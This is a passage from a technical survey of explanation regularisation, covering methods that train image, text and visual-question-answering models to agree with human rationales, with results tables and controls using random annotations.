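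A shortcut can also lie inside the object. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in testing. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Rieger and colleagues raised accuracy to 31.0% by using contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour, but not those of groups of pixels, which can carry shape. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is in a corner of the image, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% and contextual decomposition 97.2%. Contextual decomposition is also harder to apply to new designs, since it needs a separate rule for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that it may therefore be unusable on some networks, such as those based on attention.

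### Gaps between the training images

A penalty on the gradient at each training image can miss a shortcut. In the two-pixel X-ray score used earlier, 0.2L + min(1, 2T), the gradient with respect to the token is zero when its brightness is 0.9, so the network can keep the shortcut without being penalised. *Right for Better Reasons* similarly argues that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary, and it constrains influence functions instead. These estimate how the trained model would change if a training example counted for more or less.

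Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that explanation penalties work only if training also smooths the network strongly, which harms its performance. They alter the irrelevant pixels during training and require the prediction to stay the same.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient but penalise its largest value in a region around each training image. Their method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". If m is the mask of irrelevant pixels and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, the penalty is:

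λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here ξ is a change to the image, and the mask confines it to the irrelevant pixels. If this maximum is δ, then moving the irrelevant pixels by a distance r ≤ ε changes the output by at most δ·r. In the X-ray example, a region with ε = 0.5 includes tokens only slightly brighter than 0.4, where the gradient is 2, so the penalty detects the shortcut. With ε = 0.3, the region only goes down to 0.6 and the penalty is still zero.

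Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and takes the worst, and the second follows gradients to find a bad change. Both can underestimate the maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through every layer, and always overestimates the maximum.

They measured accuracy on the group of images where each network did worst, such as benign lesions without a patch:

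| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ross and colleagues' loss | Best other earlier method | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% (intervals) |
| Skin images with added decoys | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 78.1% (intervals) |
| Skin images with real patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% (sampling) |
| Plant images | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% (intervals) |

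On the real skin images, Ross and colleagues' loss function raised worst-group accuracy but cut average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The sampling version of R4 raised both. No version of R4 was best everywhere, and results varied a lot between runs. On the plant images, for example, the sampling version averaged 66.5% with a standard deviation of 29 points. The interval version lost accuracy quickly when the team changed the number of layers, and the team reported no results for it on ResNet-18, a larger standard network.

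R4 needs fewer annotations than its predecessors. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training images are enough, and on Decoy MNIST the interval version kept its accuracy until they removed every mask. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Enlarging the masks did the most damage because they then covered relevant pixels too. Shrinking them had little effect.

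The same experiments cast doubt on older results. On Decoy MNIST, the older methods performed about equally well whatever share of the images had masks, but got worse when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay either produced much of the robustness credited to the masks or was necessary for it. Weight decay could not have done this in the two-feature example, but a deep network can respond to it in many more ways. Ghitu and colleagues also acknowledge that a network penalised for using some shortcuts may rely more on the rest.

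### Whether better maps and better scores go together

Most of these studies use maps to justify the penalty and accuracy to judge it. Viviano and colleagues measured both on the same networks. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- the loss of Ross and colleagues;
- GradMask;
- ActDiff, their own method, which adds λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖ to the label loss, where o is the activity of a late layer, x is the full image and x_masked is the same image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled;
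- an adversarial version of ActDiff, in which a second network tries to tell masked images from full ones by their internal activity while the classifier learns to prevent this;
- training on the masked images alone and testing on full ones.

The first experiment used 500 artificial training images, each showing one or two crosses. A small marker in a bottom corner indicated the number of crosses, but its meaning was reversed in testing. The ordinary network learned the marker, and its AUC fell to 0 in testing. ActDiff, the adversarial method and masked training all solved the task. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the marker, but training was unstable and they never reached the best performance. On these images, networks whose saliency maps overlapped more with the crosses also tended to have a higher AUC. Masked training was an exception, because it performed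 well even though its maps still highlighted the corner.

The relationship disappeared on two datasets of real X-rays. The first was the enlarged-heart task described earlier, with its reversed link between site and disease. It had 5,542 training scans, and its mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The second had 2,696 training scans and tested for pneumonia, using X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the sick patients were scanned in one direction, and in testing 90% were scanned in the other. Its masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

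The table gives averages over 10 random seeds. Overlap is the IoU between the mask and the plain gradient map on the shifted data. The "no shift" columns come from versions of the datasets in which site or view has no link to disease.

| Training method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | Site: AUC, no shift | View: AUC | View: overlap | View: AUC, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
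| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The contrast is clearest for ActDiff, which improved the maps on the site data more than any other method but raised the AUC by only 0.03. On the view data, it raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Overlap was also lower than for the ordinary network when measured with two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and erasing parts of the image.

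On the view data, GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. That overlap was measured with plain gradients, which are close to what GradMask optimises. When Viviano and colleagues measured it by erasing parts of the image instead, GradMask's overlap was 0.08, the same as for ordinary training.

Training on masked images gave the best average AUC on the site data and helped on the view data too, but it didn't improve the gradient maps on either dataset. Viviano and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Shuffling removes the spatial information outside the mask, so the network can't learn patterns there. But the filters it learns inside the mask may respond to similar patterns elsewhere in a full image. A map can then mark pixels outside the mask even though the network never learned a shortcut from them.

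When there was no shift, several methods lowered the AUC. On the view data, masked training lowered it from 0.76 to 0.50, ActDiff to 0.60 and the adversarial method to 0.65. ActDiff's drop from 0.93 to 0.63 on the site data was a tuning problem. Allowing a much smaller λ restored its AUC to 0.93 there, but not to its original level on the view data.

The choice of settings also complicates the favourable results. Viviano and colleagues chose λ and when to stop training using validation data with the same reversed correlation as the test set. Developers may have no such data. In a second experiment, with five seeds, the validation data matched the training data and λ was 1 for every method that uses it. On the site data, masked training still scored 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. But on the view data, ActDiff scored 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training.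 Its λ had only changed from 1.6 to 1, so much of its original gain probably came from using shifted data to decide when to stop.

Another result suggests that the penalty was not the main cause. When Viviano and colleagues included tiny values of λ in the search on the view data, the search selected about 10⁻¹², and ActDiff still scored 0.71. They suspect that even very small penalties have a strong effect when the masks are small. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, could also explain the score, since the search selected one almost 600 times lower for this version of ActDiff than for ordinary training.

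The poor scores for Ross and colleagues' loss function are also hard to interpret. On both shifted datasets, the search selected the smallest λ available, 0.0001, which nearly switches the penalty off. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the two scales may not be directly comparable.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation, but they limit this claim because they used small samples and very large shifts, all the real data were medical, and none of the methods could remove a confounder inside the mask. Their results show that neither an improved map nor an improved score is good evidence of the other, but not that maps and generalisation are unrelated everywhere.

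### Penalties for unfamiliar kinds of image

Domain generalisation means training a network for sources or styles of image it has never seen, such as sketches when the training data are photographs. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, used object outlines for this purpose. In some rounds of training, they checked whether the peak of the saliency map fell on the object. If it did, they kept only the network's internal activity in the areas the map marked; otherwise, they kept only the activity inside the outline. They trained on about 25,000 photographs in ten classes and tested on six other styles, including paintings and clip art. They report better generalisation to the new styles with no noticeable loss on photographs.

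Outlines take a lot of work to produce, and some methods do without them. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) uses only Grad-CAM maps. It trains a network to keep its explanations consistent across domains and to have several different explanations for the same object, so that it does not depend on one cue. Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed training a series of networks, each penalised for using the inputs that mattered most to the previous ones, and letting an expert choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on unaltered digits, but some later ones went back to using the grey squares.

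Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, look only at the network's last layer. There, the logit for class k is a sum of products W_jk·z_j, where z_j is an internal feature and W_jk is its weight. They collect these products in a matrix R, which they call a rationale although no human marks anything, and penalise its squared distance from the running average R̄ for images of the same class:

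loss = label loss + α · average of ‖R − R̄_class‖²

They report consistent improvements over ordinary training, which is a demanding baseline. Ordinary training averaged 58.1% accuracy across five image datasets, higher than ten established alternatives.

A consistency penalty is useful when the shortcut varies between the training domains, but it can make generalisation worse when the shortcut is the same in all of them. In the two-feature example, the shortcut contributes the same amount to every training example of a class, so its penalty is zero. The core feature is wrong 10% of the time, so its contribution varies, and its penalty is 0.36w_c². The penalty would therefore shrink the weight of the core feature, which generalises, and leave the shortcut's weight unchanged.

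## Training text classifiers to agree with human highlights

In text, a rationale is usually a set of highlighted words, such as "dull" in a negative film review. Explanation regularisation trains a classifier both to predict the label and to give those words high attribution scores. It often improves results on out-of-distribution data, but the most detailed study of how it works suggests that the improvement does not come from relying more on the highlighted words.

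### How the loss works

The loss has two parts:

loss = label loss + λ · S(attribution scores, human highlights)

S measures disagreement, often as the mean absolute error, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a reviewer writes "another dull sequel" and an annotator highlights "dull", so the target scores are 0, 1 and 0. If two words were highlighted, each would have a target of 0.5. If the classifier's scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the errors are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, so S, their average, is 0.47. The gradient penalty used for images only discouraged reliance on irrelevant pixels, whereas S also rises when a highlighted word scores too low. The classifier needs highlights only during training.

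The scores can come from one layer of the network or from all layers. The classifiers in these studies are transformers, which represent each word as a vector and update the vectors in every layer. Attention weights set how much information each position takes from the others during an update. An extra summary token gathers information from the words, and the classifier makes its prediction from that token's final vector.

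Top-layer attention uses only the summary token's attention weights in the last layer. It is a local method because it describes a single layer. By that layer, the vector at the position of "dull" may contain information from any other word in the review.

Global methods follow the influence of each word through the whole network. One of them, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices A of all the layers. Each layer also passes on a copy of its input, so rollout first averages each matrix with the identity matrix I:

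R = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1, where Ã = ½A + ½I

The summary token's row of R contains each word's score. Another global method, input times gradient, scores a word by multiplying each component of its vector by the derivative of the label's score with respect to that component, then adding up the products.

### Gains on unfamiliar text

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared many versions of this loss on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, they trained a classifier on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies). For natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI.

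Besides these unseen datasets, they used two other kinds of OOD test. Contrast sets contain real examples with small edits that change the meaning. Functional tests use artificial sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation or typos.

The table shows results for unseen datasets when S is the mean absolute error. The sentiment scores are accuracies, and the inference scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The learned extractor is a model trained to produce the attribution scores.

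| Source of attribution scores | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Top-layer attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Learned extractor | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

No version significantly improved in-distribution performance, but several improved out-of-distribution performance. On the sentiment contrast set, attention guidance raised the share of examples for which the classifier got the original and every edited version right from 73.9% to 81.3%. On the inference contrast set, that share rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. In the functional tests, guidance with input times gradient consistently lowered failure rates, attention guidance had mixed results, and guidance with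 the learned extractor raised failure rates.

The results depended heavily on the source of the scores. Attention was generally best for sentiment and input times gradient for inference. Mean absolute error was the best measure of disagreement for sentiment, but no measure was consistently best for inference. On Movies, a looser rule that only requires highlighted words to score higher than the rest cut accuracy to 84.5% when the scores came from input times gradient.

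Highlights for individual reviews were not always necessary. Joshi and colleagues also marked every word that appeared in general lists of emotional words, and with input times gradient this worked about as well on the unseen datasets (95.8% on Movies). This approach mostly didn't help in the functional tests.

The effect of the number of highlights is harder to interpret. With input times gradient, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% when a random 5% of the training reviews had highlights, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. Annotators took 110 seconds on average to highlight a review and 141 seconds to label one. Joshi and colleagues found that, for a model starting with 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting (an estimated 16 reviews) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (an estimated 615 new reviews).

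These irregular results may be partly noise, because each figure is an average over only three random seeds. The ordinary classifier's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so one bad run could explain much of the apparent gain there.

### A closer look with 15 seeds

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) repeated the sentiment experiment with the same type of classifier and 15 seeds. They trained on 6,920 SST examples and tested on four OOD datasets: Movies, Yelp, IMDb film reviews, and Amazon reviews of films and television. They also asked whether the classifiers had come to rely more on the highlighted words.

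The team measured agreement with the highlights using both the guided attribution method and methods that played no part in training. Agreement is the AUC for ranking highlighted words above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the unguided methods, DecompX, splits each vector into contributions from each word and carries these through every component of the network. When they erased words from the ordinary classifier's input to test faithfulness, DecompX and a related method, ALTI, were among the best at identifying the words that mattered.

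They trained classifiers in two ways. Joint training minimises the sum of the label loss and the explanation loss, with λ chosen for good classification on ID data. Constrained training minimises the label loss while keeping the explanation loss below a limit set close to the lowest value they could reach by training on that loss alone.

| Training | Agreement by guided method, before → after | Agreement by DecompX | F1 on SST (ID) | Average F1 on four OOD sets |
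|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

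Joint training with attention more than doubled agreement with human highlights as measured by the guided method, and average OOD performance rose by 0.9 points. The classifier may not have generalised better because it relied more on the highlighted words, since agreement measured by DecompX, rollout and input times gradient hardly changed. ALTI was a partial exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. The agreement of the attention weights improved only at the top of the network.

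The results of joint training with rollout are also hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It raised average OOD performance almost as much as joint training with attention did, but agreement with the human highlights barely changed, even when measured with rollout itself. With λ chosen for classification performance, training left the explanation loss at 0.064, about twice the lowest value the team could reach.

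Most of the OOD gain came from avoiding bad runs. On Movies, attention guidance raised the average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 and reduced the standard deviation from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one benefit of explanation regularisation is that training less often produces a classifier that generalises poorly. Agreement with the highlights, measured on either ID or OOD data, did not help predict which runs would do well.

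### How the top layer can satisfy the penalty

A transformer can move information between words before its last layer, so top-layer attention can match the highlights while the prediction depends on something else. Suppose "sequel" is a shortcut in the training data, because most of the sequels there have bad reviews. A two-layer classifier could then process "another dull sequel" as follows:

1. In the lower layer, the position of "dull" takes all its attention from "sequel". Its vector now contains information about both words.
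2. In the top layer, the summary token takes all its attention from the position of "dull".
3. The classifier uses only the part of that vector that came from "sequel".

Top-layer attention gives "dull" a score of 1 and the other words 0, which matches the annotator's highlight. The explanation loss is therefore zero, but the prediction depends entirely on "sequel".

Rollout would detect some of this. If the summary token attends only to itself in the lower layer, its row of R assigns 0.5 to itself, 0.25 to "dull" and 0.25 to "sequel". The shortcut, "sequel", now has the same score as the highlighted word, "dull", so the loss is no longer zero. But rollout still gives "dull" a score of 0.25 even though it has no effect on the prediction, because attention weights show where information came from, not which parts of it the classifier uses.

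During training, a penalty on top-layer attention can influence the lower layers only through the vectors they pass upwards. A penalty on rollout also includes the lower layers' attention weights, so it constrains how those layers mix the words.

Heo and colleagues set out to produce false maps, whereas Ferreira and colleagues used a sensible target. Even so, when Ferreira and colleagues optimised that target through a local method, other methods did not confirm the resulting explanations. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing attribution methods rather than from erasing words in the guided classifiers.

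### Forcing a classifier to use the highlighted words

Constrained training with a global method did change what the classifiers relied on. With rollout, agreement with human highlights, as measured by DecompX, rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and it improved throughout the network rather than only in the top layer. But average out-of-distribution performance fell by 2.0 points with rollout and by 8.1 points with input times gradient. Training with input times gradient was also so unstable that only about one seed in three reached low values for both losses.

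Constraining attention again left DecompX almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues count this version among those that help on OOD data, but its average scores were below those of ordinary training on three of the four OOD sets.

These results show that forcing agreement with the highlights can do harm, but not that relying on the right words harms generalisation. With rollout, performance on SST fell by 3.3 points, more than the average fall on OOD data, so the constraint made the classifier worse in general rather than especially fragile on new data. The classifier's reliance on the highlighted words also changed less on unfamiliar text. On 50 Yelp reviews that the team highlighted, agreement measured by DecompX rose only from 60.3 to 67.9.

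### The case for the method

All three versions of joint training had slightly higher average scores than ordinary training on each of the four OOD sets. These twelve comparisons are not independent, because they share the same ordinary classifiers, and for attention, only the gain on Yelp is more than twice its standard error. Still, together with the larger gains that Joshi and colleagues found, these results suggest that the method can help even if the usual explanation for its success is wrong. Fewer failed runs would be useful to a developer who has no OOD data for identifying the failures.

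The highlights may also be poor targets. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) explains that people rated the sentiment of each phrase in SST rather than highlighting words directly, and an algorithm then selected the smallest phrases that accounted for the sentiment. A classifier may also need the surrounding words, in which case a constraint that pushes their scores towards zero would remove useful evidence.

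Kamp and colleagues tested whether broader highlights work better, using social media posts that several people had annotated for hate speech. Guidance improved the F1 of ModernBERT, a recent classifier, by 22% when the highlights included every word that any annotator had marked, and by 14% when they included only words that all had marked. They recommend the broader set, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer either, because the larger gain came from a lower starting score. F1 rose from 0.499 to about 0.61 with the broader set and from 0.547 to about 0.62 with the narrower one.

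Changing how training uses the highlights might help more than improving the highlights themselves. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train a classifier together with a second network that selects the most important words. Their loss favours selected words that match human highlights, are enough for the prediction, and make the prediction worse when removed. A classifier that ignored the selected words would fail the last two conditions, so it is harder to satisfy the loss with a false explanation. They report higher accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Ferreira and colleagues propose letting the network learn which layers to guide, and note that their own study covered only one pre-trained model and one task.

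### Tests on newer language models

Kamp and colleagues guided top-layer attention in four small language models with 110 to 160 million parameters. When the task was to recognise arguments about topics absent from the training data, guidance raised the F1 of BERT, a model from 2018, by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. It lowered the average F1 of the other three, including ModernBERT, by 3% to 7%. Of the 14 versions of their tasks, most of them in-distribution, guidance improved average performance on six to eight, depending on the model. They used only three seeds.

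*CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the largest models in this section, with up to 8 billion parameters, though these are still small by the standards of 2026. Another language model, following a few examples written by people, marked which words in each training text caused which others. The loss required attention to the causal words, averaged over all layers, to be at least a set multiple of attention to the other words.

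In one artificial task, the model predicted the risk of lung cancer from a list of personal attributes. Clothing size was correlated with body weight in the training data but not in the OOD test. With a medium-sized training set, guidance raised the OOD accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 64.5% to 90.5%. Most of this gain reflects an unusually poor result for ordinary training, which scored 86.3% with a smaller training set and 88.3% with a larger one. Guidance added only 2.8 points with the smaller set and 1.0 with the larger. On a harder version with more variables, guidance raised OOD accuracy from 25.4% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 49.6% to 58.5% for Llama.

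The effects on real mathematics problems were smaller. After training on one collection of problems, Llama improved by 0.4 to 3.5 points on three others. Qwen improved on all three when Han and colleagues updated all its weights, but lost 1.9 points on one of them with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. They also show that attention moved to the causal words, but attention is what their loss optimises. Averaging attention over layers constrains more of the network than using the top layer alone, but unlike rollout, it doesn't trace how information passes from one layer to the next.

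Some recent work still treats the guided scores as evidence of how a classifier decides. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that guidance changed the correlation between attention and human highlights from negative to positive, and infers that the classifier's decisions became easier for humans to interpret. The results of Ferreira and colleagues show why this inference needs checking with an unguided method. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers hate speech in several languages, uses a similar loss, with weights of 0.3 for the attention term and 0.7 for the label loss.

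## Whether the human annotations cause the gains

When a network generalises better after training on human rationales, the annotations may not be the cause. The extra loss also makes the training data harder to fit, which alone can reduce the network's reliance on shortcuts. To test this, researchers repeat the training with random annotations. If the gain remains, the content of the annotations did not cause it. Most of the evidence comes from systems that answer questions about pictures, and the result depends heavily on the training method.

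### Visual question answering and its shortcut

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. In one training set, "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport".

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a benchmark on which such guesses fail. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by opening words and answer, so that "what color is the" questions answered "white" formed one group and those answered "black" another. Then they put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. The kind of photograph stayed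 the same, so this is a correlation shift between a question's wording and its answer. On the second version, VQA-CPv2, one established network scored 25%, compared with 52% on an ordinary split of the same data.

Much of the work on this benchmark starts from UpDn, a network that detects objects in the photograph, represents each as a vector, and weights the objects by their relevance to the question. Attributions for UpDn therefore score objects rather than pixels.

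Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained UpDn to rank objects by importance as people do. Their rationales came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. Each object's human score is E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in is the average human attention inside the object's box and E_out the average outside it. The network's score for the object, α, is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's features. The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only the order of the objects:

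loss = Σ over misordered pairs |α_r − α_r′| + λ · label loss

If people looked more at a tennis racket than at the crowd, but α is 0.2 for the racket and 0.5 for the crowd, that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7% with human attention maps for only 6% of the data. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can still ignore the regions it selects.

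Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed a fault that HINT does not address. For the question "What is the man eating?", UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the object that most influenced this answer was a banana. Their method, SCR, starts from a small set I of objects that probably matter. Let S(a, v) be the sensitivity of answer a to object v, again a sum of derivatives. SCR adds two penalties to the label loss:

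strengthening = min over v in I of Σ over v′ outside I of max(0, S(correct, v′) − S(correct, v))

criticism = Σ over wrong answers a ranked above the correct one of w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*))

The strengthening penalty is zero when the correct answer is at least as sensitive to some object in I as to every object outside I. The criticism penalty makes "hot dog" less sensitive to v*, the object that gave the minimum, which here is the banana. The weight w(a) is small when the wrong answer means almost the same as the correct one, as with "cow" and "cattle".

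SCR reached 49.5% when the set I came from explanations written by people, and 48.5% when software built the set by matching nouns in the question and answer to detected objects, which required no extra annotation. Using human explanations instead of the automatic method therefore improved the result by only one point.

### Random annotations work just as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with deliberately bad annotations. For the "irrelevant" version, they replaced each human importance score s with 1 − s, so that the objects people had ignored counted most. For the "random" version, they drew the scores at random. The table gives averages over five runs on VQA-CPv2.

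| Extra loss | Annotations | Training accuracy | Test accuracy (OOD) | Yes/no questions (OOD) | "Other" questions (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT | Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT | Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT | Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR | Human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR | Irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
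| SCR | Random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Zero-answer penalty | – | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Human annotations made no detectable difference to overall test accuracy. When they were replaced with random scores that were redrawn on every pass through the data, so that the network never had a stable target, accuracy was 48.1% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions with human and bad annotations were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

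The bottom row of the table uses no information about objects. Shrestha and colleagues simply added a penalty for giving any answer a score above zero, even the correct one:

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ · BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each candidate answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training set was enough to reach 48.9%.

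The version that applies the penalty to the whole training set reached 48.2%. Its gain must come from how the penalty disturbs a short round of fine-tuning, because a network that had fully minimised the loss would gain nothing from the penalty. Suppose an answer is correct for a share q of the examples that the network can't tell apart. The loss is then lowest when the network gives that answer a score of q/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, every score is half what it would be without the penalty, so the answers keep the same order and the prediction doesn't change.

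Shrestha and colleagues attribute all of these gains to a regularisation effect, in which the added signal helps by making the training data harder to fit, whatever the signal's content. Training accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points in every version, and they propose that the network partly unlearned the link between wording and answers. If the network had started to use the photographs better, it should also have done well on data without a shift. But on the ordinary split, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when either method used human annotations.

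The breakdown by question type supports their account. Among yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. Ordinary training scored 41.1% on these questions, which is below chance. A network that answers "no" less often will improve on them without looking at the photographs, and almost all of the gain came from these questions. On "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human annotations than with random ones. But the zero-answer penalty did almost as well as the human annotations, so the content of the annotations at most prevented some harm to accuracy.

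The benchmark makes this kind of gain easy to achieve. Teney and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. They wrote a program that ignores the photograph, reads only the opening words of the question, and draws an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, compared with 43% and 12% for UpDn. They recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone, where such guessing almost never succeeds.

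They also found a possible confound in HINT and SCR. The questions with human attention maps happen to have answers distributed more like those in the test set, so fine-tuning on these questions may help regardless of what the maps contain. This could explain part of the gain from random annotations, but not the success of the zero-answer penalty, which worked on random subsets of the training data.

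Human annotations might still help a method that conveyed more of their content to the network. HINT may have failed to convey it. With human annotations, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 to 0.10, which is still very weak. With random annotations, it was 0.05. Even with human annotations, 70% of HINT's correct answers were most sensitive to an object outside the three that people had found most relevant.

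### VisFIS: a method that fails with random annotations

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, set out to build such a method and to put it through the random-annotation control. They combined four objectives, each of which uses the annotations differently. Let e mark the important objects in an input x, and let u mark the unimportant ones. The input x_e keeps only the important objects and x_u only the unimportant ones, with a fixed dummy vector in place of each missing object. The network's attribution for each object is ẽ, scaled so that the whole list has length 1, and f is the network's distribution over answers. The objectives are:

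- **Sufficiency**, CrossEntropy(f(x_e), y), trains the network to give the correct answer y from the important objects alone.
- **Uncertainty**, KL(uniform, f(x_u)), trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only the unimportant objects. KL measures the difference between two distributions.
- **Invariance**, ‖ẽ_u‖₁, is the sum of the absolute attributions on unimportant objects, which training pushes towards zero.
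- **Alignment**, 1 − cos(ẽ, e), falls as the attributions and the annotations point in more similar directions.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the cube?" and the scene contains a red cube, a blue ball and a green cylinder. Sufficiency deletes the ball and the cylinder and still requires the answer "red". Uncertainty deletes the cube and requires the network to favour no answer. If the attributions are 0.6 for the cube, 0.8 for the ball and 0 for the cylinder, the invariance penalty is 0.8. The annotation is 1 for the cube and 0 for the rest, so its cosine with the attributions is 0.6 and the alignment penalty is 0.4. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input, whereas invariance and alignment constrain the explanation.

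The main tests used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The software that drew the scenes also produced exact masks of the relevant objects, so the annotations contain the kind of information a careful person would give, without human error. Ying and colleagues created a shift similar to the one in VQA-CP by grouping questions according to their opening words, then putting 80% of each group in one set and 20% in the other.

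| Training of UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 |
| HINT-style ranking loss | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| SCR-style ranking loss | 71.5 | 37.3 |
| Masking random objects, no annotations | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| VisFIS, real annotations | 72.8 | 43.8 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.7 | 33.3 |

VisFIS raised OOD accuracy by 7.0 points with human annotations but lowered it by 3.5 points with random ones. Unlike HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2, VisFIS also raised ID accuracy, so its OOD gain did not come merely from fitting the training data less closely. The HINT-style and SCR-style losses did no better than masking random objects, which fits the earlier finding that they convey little information.

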